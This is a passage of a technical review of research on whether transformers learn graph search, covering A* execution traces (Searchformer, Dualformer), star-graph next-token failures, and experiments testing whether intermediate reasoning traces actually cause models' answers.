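Whether a transformer learns one of these algorithms depends heavily on its training graphs. Saparov and colleagues first generated graphs by connecting vertices at random. Most of the resulting problems required looking only one or two steps ahead, and problems became exponentially rarer with each extra step they required. A network trained on these graphs did badly on problems that required five steps, although its training data included some of them.

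They then generated "balanced" data, in which every number of steps was equally common and simple rules did not reveal the answer. A network trained on this data solved nearly all the problems in every test set, including the random graphs. Training went similarly when they wrote the edges as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

Problems can also be too hard to teach the algorithm. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a related task in which the network must decide, for every pair of vertices, whether any path connects them. They proved their main results for a simplified transformer, in which each layer appends its output to the vectors instead of adding it:

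new part = ReLU(h W hᵀ) h / n

Here h contains a row for each of the n vertices, W contains the layer's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At first, h records only which vertices are neighbours.

Each layer can triple the network's reach because the formula contains h three times. Suppose each row covers all vertices within distance d. The product h W hᵀ can link two vertices whose rows overlap, and these can be up to 2d apart. Multiplying by h again adds everything within d of the second vertex, which extends the reach to 3d. Starting from a reach of 1, L layers therefore cover a distance of 3^L. Two layers cover a distance of 9, which is enough for the chain of eight edges. In matrix terms, the network computes powers of the table of neighbours, whose k-th power shows which vertices are within k steps of each other.

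A graph's diameter is the greatest distance between any two vertices that a path connects. Ye and colleagues proved that a network with L layers can solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L. They also proved that any L-layer network with no negative weights fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1. In experiments that did not restrict the weights, two-layer networks were over 99% accurate for pairs of vertices up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks for pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable at greater distances.

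The exact limit depends on the transformer's design. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) places the growth in the number of steps between doubling and tripling per layer when the task is to follow a chain of facts. The order in which the facts appear also matters. A three-layer network learned to follow three steps perfectly, but its accuracy was 46.1% for four steps and 25.1% for five.

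If the training data contain many connected graphs that exceed the limit, the algorithm gives wrong answers for their most distant pairs of vertices. A heuristic can improve those answers by predicting that two vertices are connected if both have a high degree, meaning many edges. This is often right in random graphs. It fails when a graph consists of two separate groups, each with an edge between every pair of its vertices, because all the degrees are high but no path joins the groups.

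Ye and colleagues showed that, under certain symmetry assumptions, the weights of the simplified transformer split into one part that computes matrix powers and another that uses vertex degrees. They then analysed how training changes each part and found that disconnected graphs weaken the degree heuristic, because it gives false positives on them, while connected graphs whose diameter exceeds the limit strengthen it. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. The number of vertices matters only indirectly, since a graph with many vertices can have a small diameter.

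Standard transformers behaved as this analysis predicts. A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 vertices was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains. Two layers should have been enough, since the longest distance in these chains is nine. Adding more layers did not help. When Ye and colleagues removed every training graph with a diameter above nine, the same kind of transformer succeeded on the chains.

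Restricting the training graphs too much also caused problems. A one-layer version of the simplified transformer can reach three steps, but it did not generalize to three when its training graphs had diameters of at most two. The most useful training data therefore include problems up to the model's limit and few beyond it.

### Larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on balanced data, using 14 random initializations for each graph size. Even with this data, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Too few layers are unlikely to be the reason, because even seven doublings would cover 128 steps.

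They next fixed the graphs at 31 vertices and varied the number of parameters. Larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but a network's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed to solve the task.

Letting the network write intermediate steps made the task easier. In one version, the network saw the vertices that a depth-first search had visited so far and predicted the next one. In another, it chose a visited vertex that had an unexplored neighbour, then named the neighbour. Three or four layers were enough for these tasks, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned the depth-first task from fewer examples, but used so much more computation per example that they had no overall advantage.

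Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not give future transformers robust search abilities. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from very small networks trained only on graphs. They acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. Lehnert and colleagues did train transformers to solve mazes using written A* steps.

### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that looks even easier. Several arms of equal length extend from a central vertex, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The network receives the edges in random order and has to write the path from the centre to the goal, which requires a choice only at the first step.

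In these experiments, networks chose the first step at random, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. Transformers trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 model and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, all failed this way, even though they fitted their 200,000 training examples perfectly and the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the training method in which a language model predicts each token with all the correct earlier tokens in its input. Once the network has the first vertex of an arm, it can find each later vertex by looking up a single edge. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check for it, they gave trained networks a random first vertex. The networks nearly always followed the arm from that vertex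 to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Because of the cheat, the network can learn to trace an arm only from predicting the first vertex. It learns very little from this, because tracing an arm takes several lookups in a row and one mistake makes the answer useless. If the network had to find the right combination of four operations, each from ten possibilities, only one of 10,000 combinations would work, and nothing would show which of the others were close.

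When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the paths, so that the network wrote them from the goal to the centre, even networks trained from scratch learned the task. Each step is then a single lookup, and the written answer is also a record of backward chaining. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training also worked for some of the smaller star graphs. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to find paths in trees when it writes out its steps.

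The later replies accept that the original setup fails but dispute the reason. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) trained networks to output only the first vertex, which gave them no opportunity to cheat, and they still failed. So the networks fail because they lack training on the intermediate steps, not because the cheat interferes with learning directly. Frydenlund also proved that transformers can represent solutions to the task, including one that uses the same doubling as path-merging. After Frydenlund added layers and showed it the same graphs with different goals, a network in which every position can attend to every other learned the task in at least 91% of runs.

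Ordinary language models, whose positions can attend only to earlier ones, did not learn it until the following year. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several small changes that worked: masking some of the earlier tokens, placing the goal partway along an arm, varying the length of the arms, or training on a kind of branching tree and testing on stars. Most of these changes leave the cheat available, but they all also train the network on shorter versions of the problem. This explains why Saparov and colleagues succeeded with graphs of varied shapes and sizes. It would also fit the trees of Brinkmann and colleagues, where each junction further along the path presents a shorter problem of the same kind.

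These results refute the claim that next-token training cannot teach a transformer this task. They also weaken Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture that the same failure affects complex tasks such as writing stories, since those tasks probably contain many easier subproblems. But none of the changes worked reliably as the number or length of the arms increased, even though the largest graphs had only five arms or 15 vertices per arm.

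Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that planning was not the main difficulty. The network first had to match the vertex at the start of each arm with the one at its end, which requires no choice between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The network generally learned to list the starting vertices in order, but not to follow the edges from them to the ends of the arms. Frydenlund therefore cautions against using graph search to represent search in general. The vertices are arbitrary labels with new connections in every example, so the network has to reconstruct the graph before it can look for a path, whereas the 64 squares of a chessboard are the same in every position.

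## Learning A* from its execution traces

Lehnert and colleagues trained networks on logs of A* searching mazes, not just on the solutions. Each log included the places A* explored that were not on the final route, and was followed by the route itself. The networks learned to write such logs for new mazes. After further training, one network, which the researchers named Searchformer, wrote shorter logs than A* itself produces.

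### A maze in tokens

A* always picks the frontier place with the lowest sum of steps taken from the start and estimated steps left to the goal, and explores from there next. It picks a place 10 steps from the start with an estimate of 6 (total 16) before one 8 steps from the start with an estimate of 9 (total 17).

The log records "create" when A* adds a place to the frontier and "close" when A* chooses a place from it. Each entry gives the place's two coordinates, then the cost so far and the estimate, with a letter c to distinguish costs from coordinates. Lehnert and colleagues illustrate this with a 3-by-3 maze that has its start at (0, 2) and its goal at (1, 0).

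| Entry | What A* does |
| --- | --- |
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Adds the start: 0 steps taken, 3 estimated |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Chooses the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Adds its only open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Chooses that neighbour |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Adds one of two new neighbours |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Adds the other |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Chooses (0, 0), which ties with (1, 1) |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Adds the goal |
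| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Chooses the goal and stops |

Four "plan" entries follow, giving the route (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). Every total in this log is 3, so A* has to break a tie whenever it has a choice. Exploring from (1, 1) would have led to an equally short route. A deterministic version of A* always breaks ties the same way, and the network has to learn that rule from examples.

### What one forward pass has to work out

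After the network outputs "close", the next token is the first coordinate of the place A* would choose. One forward pass therefore has to find the places that have a "create" entry but no "close" entry, add each one's two costs, pick the lowest total and break any tie. Attention can process all the entries in parallel, so this doesn't need a long chain of steps. The next few passes can copy the remaining numbers from the chosen place's "create" entry.

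To write a new "create" entry, the network has to find a neighbour of the place it just closed and check that it isn't a wall and that the log doesn't already contain an equally good route to it. Then it adds 1 to the cost so far and counts the horizontal and vertical steps to the goal.

The text thus records the search so far, and the weights encode the rule for choosing the next place to explore. Other formats leave less for the network to compute. The logs in *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) list and number all the unvisited states at every step, so the network only has to output a number.

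Writing the plan is harder than it looks because the log omits the links that A* follows backwards from the goal, and the plan has to begin at the start. At (0, 1), the network has to choose between (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the same cost. In a large maze, it may have to work out which of several explored branches reached the goal, without writing any intermediate steps. Lehnert and colleagues did not examine the networks' activations to find out how they do this.

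### Traces compared with answers alone

Lehnert and colleagues trained both kinds of network on mazes in which 30% to 50% of the cells were walls. For deterministic A*, they used an exact-match test, in which the network has one attempt and every token must match A*'s output. An answer-only network has to reproduce only the plan, while a trace-trained network must also reproduce the much longer log.

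The trace-trained networks did better anyway. They answered more than 90% of the test mazes without a wrong token, in sequences thousands of tokens long. If errors are independent, this means at most about one error per 19,000 tokens for sequences of 2,000 tokens. Answer-only networks needed the largest training sets to match the worst trace-trained network, and their accuracy fell sharply with 100,000 mazes or fewer. Making them bigger helped little. The smallest trace-trained network, with 15 million parameters, beat an answer-only network with 175 million.

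Lehnert and colleagues also used a randomized A*, which breaks ties and orders neighbours at random. A maze then has many correct logs, so they sampled 64 answers per maze and counted it as solved if any answer contained a shortest route, regardless of its log. This is a much easier test, since a network with an independent 5% chance of success on each sample would pass 96% of the time. Anyone using the network this way would also need a separate program to check the 64 routes and keep the shortest valid one.

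*Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) reports best-of-64 scores for answer-only and trace-trained networks, each with 15 million parameters and trained on 100,000 mazes. The answer-only network's score fell from 72.0% on 15-by-15 mazes to 30.0% on 30-by-30 mazes, while the trace-trained network's score fell only from 94.6% to 93.3%. With a single attempt at a 30-by-30 maze, even a trace-trained network with 175 million parameters found the expected route 70.2% of the time.

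Lehnert and colleagues attribute the advantage of traces to the extra computation the network can do while writing them. But Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, beat that 70.2% without traces. They trained their network to fill in randomly hidden parts of the text instead of always predicting the next token. On the same 30-by-30 mazes, it found the expected route 85.5% of the time with only 8 million parameters.

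Some of this difference may come from longer training. Nolte and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 passes through 100,000 mazes, whereas Lehnert and colleagues' settings amount to 64 passes through a set of that size. However, when Nolte and colleagues compared the two training methods themselves on another kind of 30-by-30 maze, filling in hidden parts scored 93.8% and next-token prediction 18.8%. So much of the weakness of answer-only networks seems to come from next-token prediction, as Bachmann and Nagarajan argued for star graphs. Written search helps a network trained that way, but these mazes do not require it. (Training on corrupted A* traces tests whether the steps in a trace even need to be right.)

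### Training a network on its own shorter traces

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares called docks. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, for example by putting a box in a corner. Lehnert and colleagues used 7-by-7 grids with two boxes, two docks and two extra walls. A* estimated the remaining distance by matching each box to its nearest dock and adding up the horizontal and vertical steps.

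They first trained a network on logs from randomized A*, so that it would write different logs for the same puzzle. They then repeated the following procedure, which they call search dynamics bootstrapping, three times:

1. The network writes 32 answers to each training puzzle.
2. A program finds the shortest answer that ends in an optimal plan. If it is shorter than the puzzle's current training example, it replaces that example.
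3. The network trains for another 10,000 steps on the updated set.

The table gives results on 200 new puzzles. "Solved" includes plans that are longer than necessary.

| Network | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-only | 45M | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Answer-only | 175M | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Answer-only | 757M | 96.5% | 92.2% |
| Trained on A* logs | 45M | 92.5% | 90.8% |
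| Trained on A* logs | 175M | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Searchformer, three rounds | 45M | 95.5% | 93.7% |

Traces help less on these puzzles than in mazes. The two 175M networks solve almost the same share of puzzles, although the trace-trained one finds more optimal plans. Searchformer's gain of 2.9 percentage points over its starting network is uncertain, since each network's score has a standard error of 1.6 points. The puzzles were also fairly easy for A*, because some logs reached almost 100,000 tokens and Lehnert and colleagues excluded those longer than 10,000 to save memory.

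The reduction in length is clearer. On puzzles it solved optimally, Searchformer's logs were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. When Su and colleagues averaged the lengths of all answers, right or wrong, the reduction was only 9%, from 3,600 tokens for the network before bootstrapping to 3,283 for Searchformer.

### Better search or a learned heuristic

Lehnert and colleagues conclude that Searchformer no longer imitates A* and has discovered a more efficient way to search. But a departure from A* is only one of two possible explanations for the shorter logs.

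A* must explore every state whose estimated total path length is lower than the length of the shortest solution, because such a state might lead to something shorter. It can explore states whose estimate equals that length in any order. A lucky run goes straight to the goal, while an unlucky one explores many of these tied states first. Picking the shortest of 32 logs favours lucky runs, so the network could learn a heuristic for breaking ties while still running A*.

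Alternatively, the network might skip states that A* has to explore, predicting that they lead nowhere. Its plan would then not be guaranteed to be the shortest. Lehnert and colleagues compared the lengths of the logs, which cannot show which explanation is right. Checking whether the shortened logs still contain every state that A* must explore would show this. Su and colleagues describe the network's logs as sketches of the search process, which suggests that the network leaves some steps out.

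In both cases the network still searches, since it writes down several candidates with their costs and chooses among them. It examines fewer candidates because a heuristic in its weights replaces some of the search. AlphaZero's network similarly reduces the number of positions its search has to examine.

### Traces with parts missing

Su and colleagues built on this by removing parts of the logs at random during training. In the maze experiments, they trained their network, Dualformer, on the full log 45% of the time and on the plan alone 5% of the time. The other 50% was split equally among three reduced versions of the log. The first left out the "close" entries, the second also left out the costs, and the third left out both of these and 30% of the "create" entries.

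The user can choose how the trained network answers by supplying the first word. "Plan" makes it give the route immediately (fast mode), and "create" makes it write a log first (slow mode). Without a first word, it chooses for itself (auto mode), and it writes logs more often for larger mazes and those with more walls. These are the best-of-64 results for 30-by-30 mazes:

| Network | Average log length in tokens | Shortest route found |
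| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-only | None | 30.0% |
| Dualformer, fast mode | None | 80.0% |
| Full A* logs | 1,538 | 93.3% |
| Dualformer, slow mode | 854 | 97.6% |
| Dualformer, auto mode | 617 | 96.6% |

Dualformer's results in fast mode are the most interesting evidence about internal search. Few of its training examples had a plan without a log, yet it gives much better immediate answers than a network trained only on bare plans. Training on search logs therefore improved what the network can compute without writing one. The partial logs matter, because networks trained on a mixture of full logs and bare plans did worse in both modes. Perhaps the gaps in a log force the network to work out the missing steps internally.

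The best-of-64 test exaggerates the difference somewhat. The answer-only network found an average of 1.9 different correct routes per maze in 64 attempts, compared with 18.2 for fast mode, so most of its attempts were repeats. In 14% of the mazes, fast mode found a shortest route only once or twice in 64 attempts.

Su and colleagues also trained on 20-by-20 mazes with 30% to 50% walls, then tested slow mode at other wall densities. With 60% walls, it found a shortest route in 68% of the mazes. With 10% or 20% walls, it solved none of the 50 mazes at each density, even with 64 attempts per maze. A* has no such weakness and usually solves open mazes easily, because few walls force a detour.

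Su and colleagues suspect that the descriptions of these mazes were too short for the network, since a maze with fewer walls has a shorter description. This may be right, but Dualformer solved every 20-by-10 maze they tried. If those mazes had the usual density, they had 60 to 100 walls, comparable to the 80 in a 20-by-20 maze with 20% walls, so short descriptions can't be the whole explanation. The network learned a procedure that looks like A* on familiar mazes but breaks down on some that A* would solve easily.

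### Learning from several imperfect planners

A* finds a shortest route if one exists, so a network that imitated it perfectly would too. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead used planners that often fail. Their task was Countdown, a game where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, one can add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract 80 from 98.

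Twelve versions of breadth-first and depth-first search produced 500,000 logs, of which only 57% reached the target. The searches relied on simple heuristics, such as the difference between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. If the target is 18 and the remaining numbers are 98 and 80, this heuristic gives a distance of 160, although subtracting 80 from 98 solves the problem. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that the searches needed heuristics because exhaustive search would produce logs too long for a transformer to process.

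These logs record the states, the operations tried and the jumps back to earlier states. Unlike Searchformer's logs, they contain no heuristic values, so the network has to learn to judge which states are promising.

A 250-million-parameter network trained on the logs solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for one trained on correct solutions alone. The states it visited overlapped most with those of a version of depth-first search, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical states, so it did not copy any single planner. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further on its own successful logs, or with a reward for short, correct ones, which added 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved networks also solved some problems that none of the twelve planners had solved, though only about 4% of that set.

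Comparing the 51% with the 26% favors the trace-trained network, which can try many combinations in one answer, while the answer-only network gives a single solution. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of network the same amount of computation by letting the answer-only network make repeated attempts. The answer-only network then did better than the trace-trained network on Countdown but worse on Sudoku. Choosing among the attempts requires a program that recognizes a correct answer, which is easy to write for both games.

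Qin and colleagues found that imitation limited the trace-trained network. It solved roughly the same problems as the depth-first search it had copied and made a similar number of mistakes. Because that search solved only 57% of the problems, enlarging the network from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't improve its results. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers instead of agreement with the depth-first search, the network solved nearly 70% and its search looked less like the original.

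Leaving out the last step of each branch in the training logs also helped, and the network then performed as well as the one trained only on answers. The network can evidently do that step within a forward pass. With two numbers left, there are only four operations to try, so it might test them in parallel or recognize familiar sums. In principle, a forward pass can look further ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that performs depth-first search and looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or nine steps with six layers. It also proves that gradient-based training can produce this network from suitable step-by-step examples.

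### Writing out a game tree

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to chess in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They first trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer to list moves and their values in four board games, and to write the position that follows a move. The chess values came from Stockfish. Without search, the transformer played chess about as well as the 270M-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues.

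Schultz and colleagues then trained the network on written minimax trees. The prompt gives the depth of the tree and the number of moves to consider at each position. The network lists the moves with their values, writes the position after each of the best moves, evaluates the replies and carries the results back to the root. They call this a single model call, but the network writes one continuous text over many forward passes.

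In one example, the network first rated a move to d6 highest. After examining the replies to its top three moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its playing strength rose with the size of the tree, up to four moves per position and two levels of search. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, although a tree of the right shape can still contain wrong values.

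This is clearly search, since the network writes out alternatives and compares them. The network still estimates the value at the end of each branch heuristically, without any further look-ahead in the text.

Schultz and colleagues also had an ordinary MCTS program run the search, using the network to suggest moves, evaluate positions and work out the results of moves. This raised the network's rating on their scale from 2923 to 2988 with 100 rounds per move and to 3209 with 2,000. The roughly 300-point gain they highlight comes from this setup, not from the written trees.

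### Keeping the search memory outside the text

A search log gets longer with every step, and the network has to find the relevant entries among all the earlier ones. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, attribute the lower accuracy of Lehnert and colleagues' networks on harder tasks to this. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the chance of an error at each step rises towards that of random guessing as irrelevant text accumulates. Thousands of error-free tokens in the maze logs suggest the effect is small at those lengths.

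Their own system stores the search memory in numbered blocks outside the network. At each step, the network reads one block, writes new ones and specifies which block to read next, so its input stays about the same length. Small transformers trained this way solved more than 99% of new problems in BlocksWorld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and in a puzzle where a stack of pancakes must be sorted by flipping the top part.

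The procedures that Futuhi and Sturtevant taught for BlocksWorld and the pancake puzzle never compare alternatives, so neither result involves search. In BlocksWorld, the network puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks. In the pancake puzzle, it moves the largest unsorted pancake into place and repeats. A version that replaces the numbered blocks with a stack, where the network can read only the latest entry, does carry out depth-first search in mazes. The stack records where to backtrack, and the network only has to work out the next step.

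## Whether the content of a trace matters

A network that writes a search trace and then gives the right answer may not have used the trace to find it. A transformer computes something at every token, and its answer can depend on those hidden computations as well as on the text. A correct answer therefore does not show that the trace is valid, meaning that every step obeys the rules of the algorithm and the steps lead to the answer given. Even a valid trace does not show that the trace caused the answer, meaning that a different trace would have led to a different answer.

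Whether the trace is valid, whether the answer is correct, and whether the trace caused the answer are separate questions. A network could write a flawless A* log and then give a route that the log doesn't support. It could also make one illegal step far from the route and still derive the correct route from the rest of the log, so that an invalid trace caused a correct answer. A program can check the answer and the trace, but testing whether the trace caused the answer requires changing the trace.

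### Checking the logs

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, using Searchformer's format of an A* log followed by a route. They wrote a validator that replays a network's log while keeping its own frontier and closed set. It rejects a log that contains a malformed entry, enters a wall, adds a place that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a place that isn't on the frontier. The log must also reach the goal and imply the route the network gives. The validator's listed errors don't include closing a place when another on the frontier has a lower total, so a "valid" log is a legal search but might not be the one A* would carry out.

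The mazes came from five generators. Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and randomized depth-first search all produce mazes without loops, so only one route connects any two places. Kruskal's mazes tend to have short dead ends, while depth-first search tends to produce long corridors. The other two allow loops. One carves out caves by a random "drunkard's walk", and the other, from Lehnert and colleagues, places walls at random.

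A network trained on Wilson mazes solved 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of those correct answers came with a valid log. A network trained and tested on mazes with random walls solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct answers came with a valid log. The connection between correct answers and valid logs was weaker on harder problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another network on Wilson mazes for which A* needs 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. When they tested it on mazes that need 4,000 to 4,500, its accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%, and the share of correct answers with a valid log fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. Longer logs offer more chances for an error, but at a constant error rate per token, roughly 78% would still have been valid.

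### Logs from other mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues next shuffled the logs among the training mazes. Each example now contained a maze, a log of A* searching an unrelated maze, and the correct route for the first maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes that each network solved.

| Training mazes and logs | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
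| Wilson, no logs | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct logs | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped logs | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct logs | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped logs | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The networks trained on swapped logs never produced a valid log. They still did about as well as the others on Wilson mazes, and much better when the training mazes had random walls. With a second random initialization, the advantage on random walls was smaller but still large (86.8% against 64.9%).

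A network that writes a log of some other maze can't be using that log to find the route. A network trained on correct logs might still use its own, because two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways. A direct test would alter a log entry while the network is writing and check whether the route changes. Valmeekam and colleagues did not do this, but they found that in 8% of its answers across the five test sets, the Wilson network wrote a legal log that implied one route and then gave another. So the log does not completely determine the route.

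The errors also suggest an ordinary reason why the swapped networks do better on unfamiliar mazes. Malformed entries spoiled 36% of the logs from the Wilson network trained on correct logs, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart. A network trained to write a log that matches the maze may make errors before it reaches the route if the maze is unlike its training data, whereas a network trained on swapped logs can write a familiar kind of log for any maze.

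### Length and difficulty

A long trace doesn't necessarily mean that a model is working on a hard problem, though people often read it that way. Valmeekam and colleagues found that the length of the Wilson network's logs had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of A*'s logs on Wilson mazes, but only 0.02 on mazes with random walls. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, also tested a Wilson-trained network on 100 mazes with no walls at all. The network found a valid route in only five, and sometimes kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

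They conclude that a log's length depends on how close a maze is to the training data rather than on how hard it is. This is a good reason not to infer difficulty from length, but the Wilson network solved none of the mazes with random walls, so the correlation of 0.02 comes from failed searches. On mazes the network could usually solve, ranking the problems by the length of its logs gave almost the same order as ranking them by the length of A*'s. An empty grid is also less trivial for A* than for a person, because every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same estimated total path length, and A* may explore many of them before it finishes.

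### Reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the networks further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. They rewarded correct routes regardless of what the log contained.

On Wilson mazes, the accuracy of the network trained on correct logs rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and nearly all its correct answers still had valid logs. On mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the valid share of correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows that all of this gain came from correct routes with invalid logs, which rose from about 11% to 50% of these mazes, while correct routes with valid logs fell from about 46% to 39%. The networks trained on swapped logs also improved, to 99.5% on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on random walls, without ever producing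 a valid log.

### Why an unrelated log might help

One possible explanation is extra computation, since every token in the log gives the network another position where it can store and process facts about the maze. The network of Brinkmann and colleagues similarly stored partial paths at commas. However, the extra positions mostly let the network do more work in parallel. The chain of dependent steps gets longer only if the network writes its results into the text.

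Valmeekam and colleagues favour a different explanation, that networks benefit from a consistent pattern in their training data. They trained networks on 50,000 Wilson mazes with different proportions of swapped logs. Accuracy fell when some logs were swapped, but recovered when all were. Mixing two kinds of log therefore does harm, but consistency doesn't explain why unrelated logs are better than none, since training on bare answers is also consistent.

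A swapped log also keeps some useful content. It records moves between neighbouring cells and costs that rise by one with each step, so predicting it could teach a network the geometry of the grid. The benefit would then arise during training and wouldn't require a log at test time. Dualformer's fast mode makes this plausible, because training on logs improved the routes it gave without writing one. (Those logs did describe the right mazes.)

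Two experiments missing from *Beyond Semantics* would help to separate these explanations. The first would replace the logs with meaningless filler of the same length, which would keep the extra positions and the consistent format but remove the content. The second would make a network trained on swapped logs answer immediately, to show whether it needs to write anything first.

### A task that needs the steps

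Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran related comparisons on artificial school arithmetic problems. Each problem defines quantities in terms of one another, and the trace works them out one at a time. A program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. They trained transformers on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Besides swapping traces between problems, they scrambled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the remaining sentences intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

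| Training trace | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the networks trained on swapped traces had learned almost nothing useful for the longest problems. They did slightly worse than networks that wrote no trace, so extra tokens and a consistent format alone did not help here. The scrambled traces never passed the checker either, but they helped a great deal, presumably because they still contained the names and values, which the network could use when writing later sentences.

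Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the mazes gave a different result because the unfamiliar ones change the layout of a grid of fixed size, while harder arithmetic problems need a longer chain of dependent steps. This fits what extra positions can and can't do. Saparov and colleagues found that, in small graphs, a transformer can find long paths in few layers by merging sets of reachable places, so it may not need the written steps to solve a maze. Giving the longer Wilson mazes to a network trained on swapped logs could test this, since Valmeekam and colleagues tried them only on a network trained on correct logs.

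The arithmetic also shows how little an invalid trace may reveal about causation. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers from the network trained on correct traces came with an invalid trace, 750 in total. In 377 of these, a step used the wrong quantity. But in 353 of the 377, the wrong quantity happened to have the right value, or the network later multiplied the error by zero. The written steps still led to the answer, so they may well have caused it. (Most of the other invalid traces could not be parsed.)

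Puduppully and colleagues also found that networks' tendency to produce minimal traces, which contain only the quantities the question needs, depends partly on the training traces. Earlier researchers had taken this tendency as evidence that the networks plan, but the training traces were themselves minimal. When the training traces included every quantity in the problem, the share of minimal traces the networks produced fell from 99.9% to 40.2% at 15 operations. Asking a network trained on minimal traces about a different quantity in the same problem also made it include more unnecessary steps, mostly from the chain that the original question required. But fewer than 10% of its correct answers included such steps, so it usually adjusted to the new question.

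### The case against reading traces as reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue from the maze results and similar work that people should not treat a model's intermediate text as a record of how it reached its answer. They accept that the text can be meaningful, but say the meaning may be a coincidence inherited from the training data. They suggest, in what they call speculation, that a trace works as an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it. They recommend using an independent program to check the answer itself.

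The evidence that a trace's content is unimportant is weaker than it first appears, partly because of an experiment in the appendix of *Beyond Semantics*. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with correct traces, swapped traces or no traces. The traces were written in English. On new Wilson mazes, the model solved 99.7% when trained without traces, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On depth-first mazes, which were less familiar, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, so correct traces helped considerably and swapped traces did not help. On both kinds of maze, every correct answer from the model trained on correct traces also came with a valid trace. On drunkard's-walk mazes, however, the model trained without traces did best. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their main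 experiments, which seems to overstate the agreement.

Kambhampati and colleagues also cite Dualformer as evidence that wrong traces improve performance. But Su and colleagues made Dualformer's training traces by removing entries from correct logs, and the remaining entries were still true of the maze.

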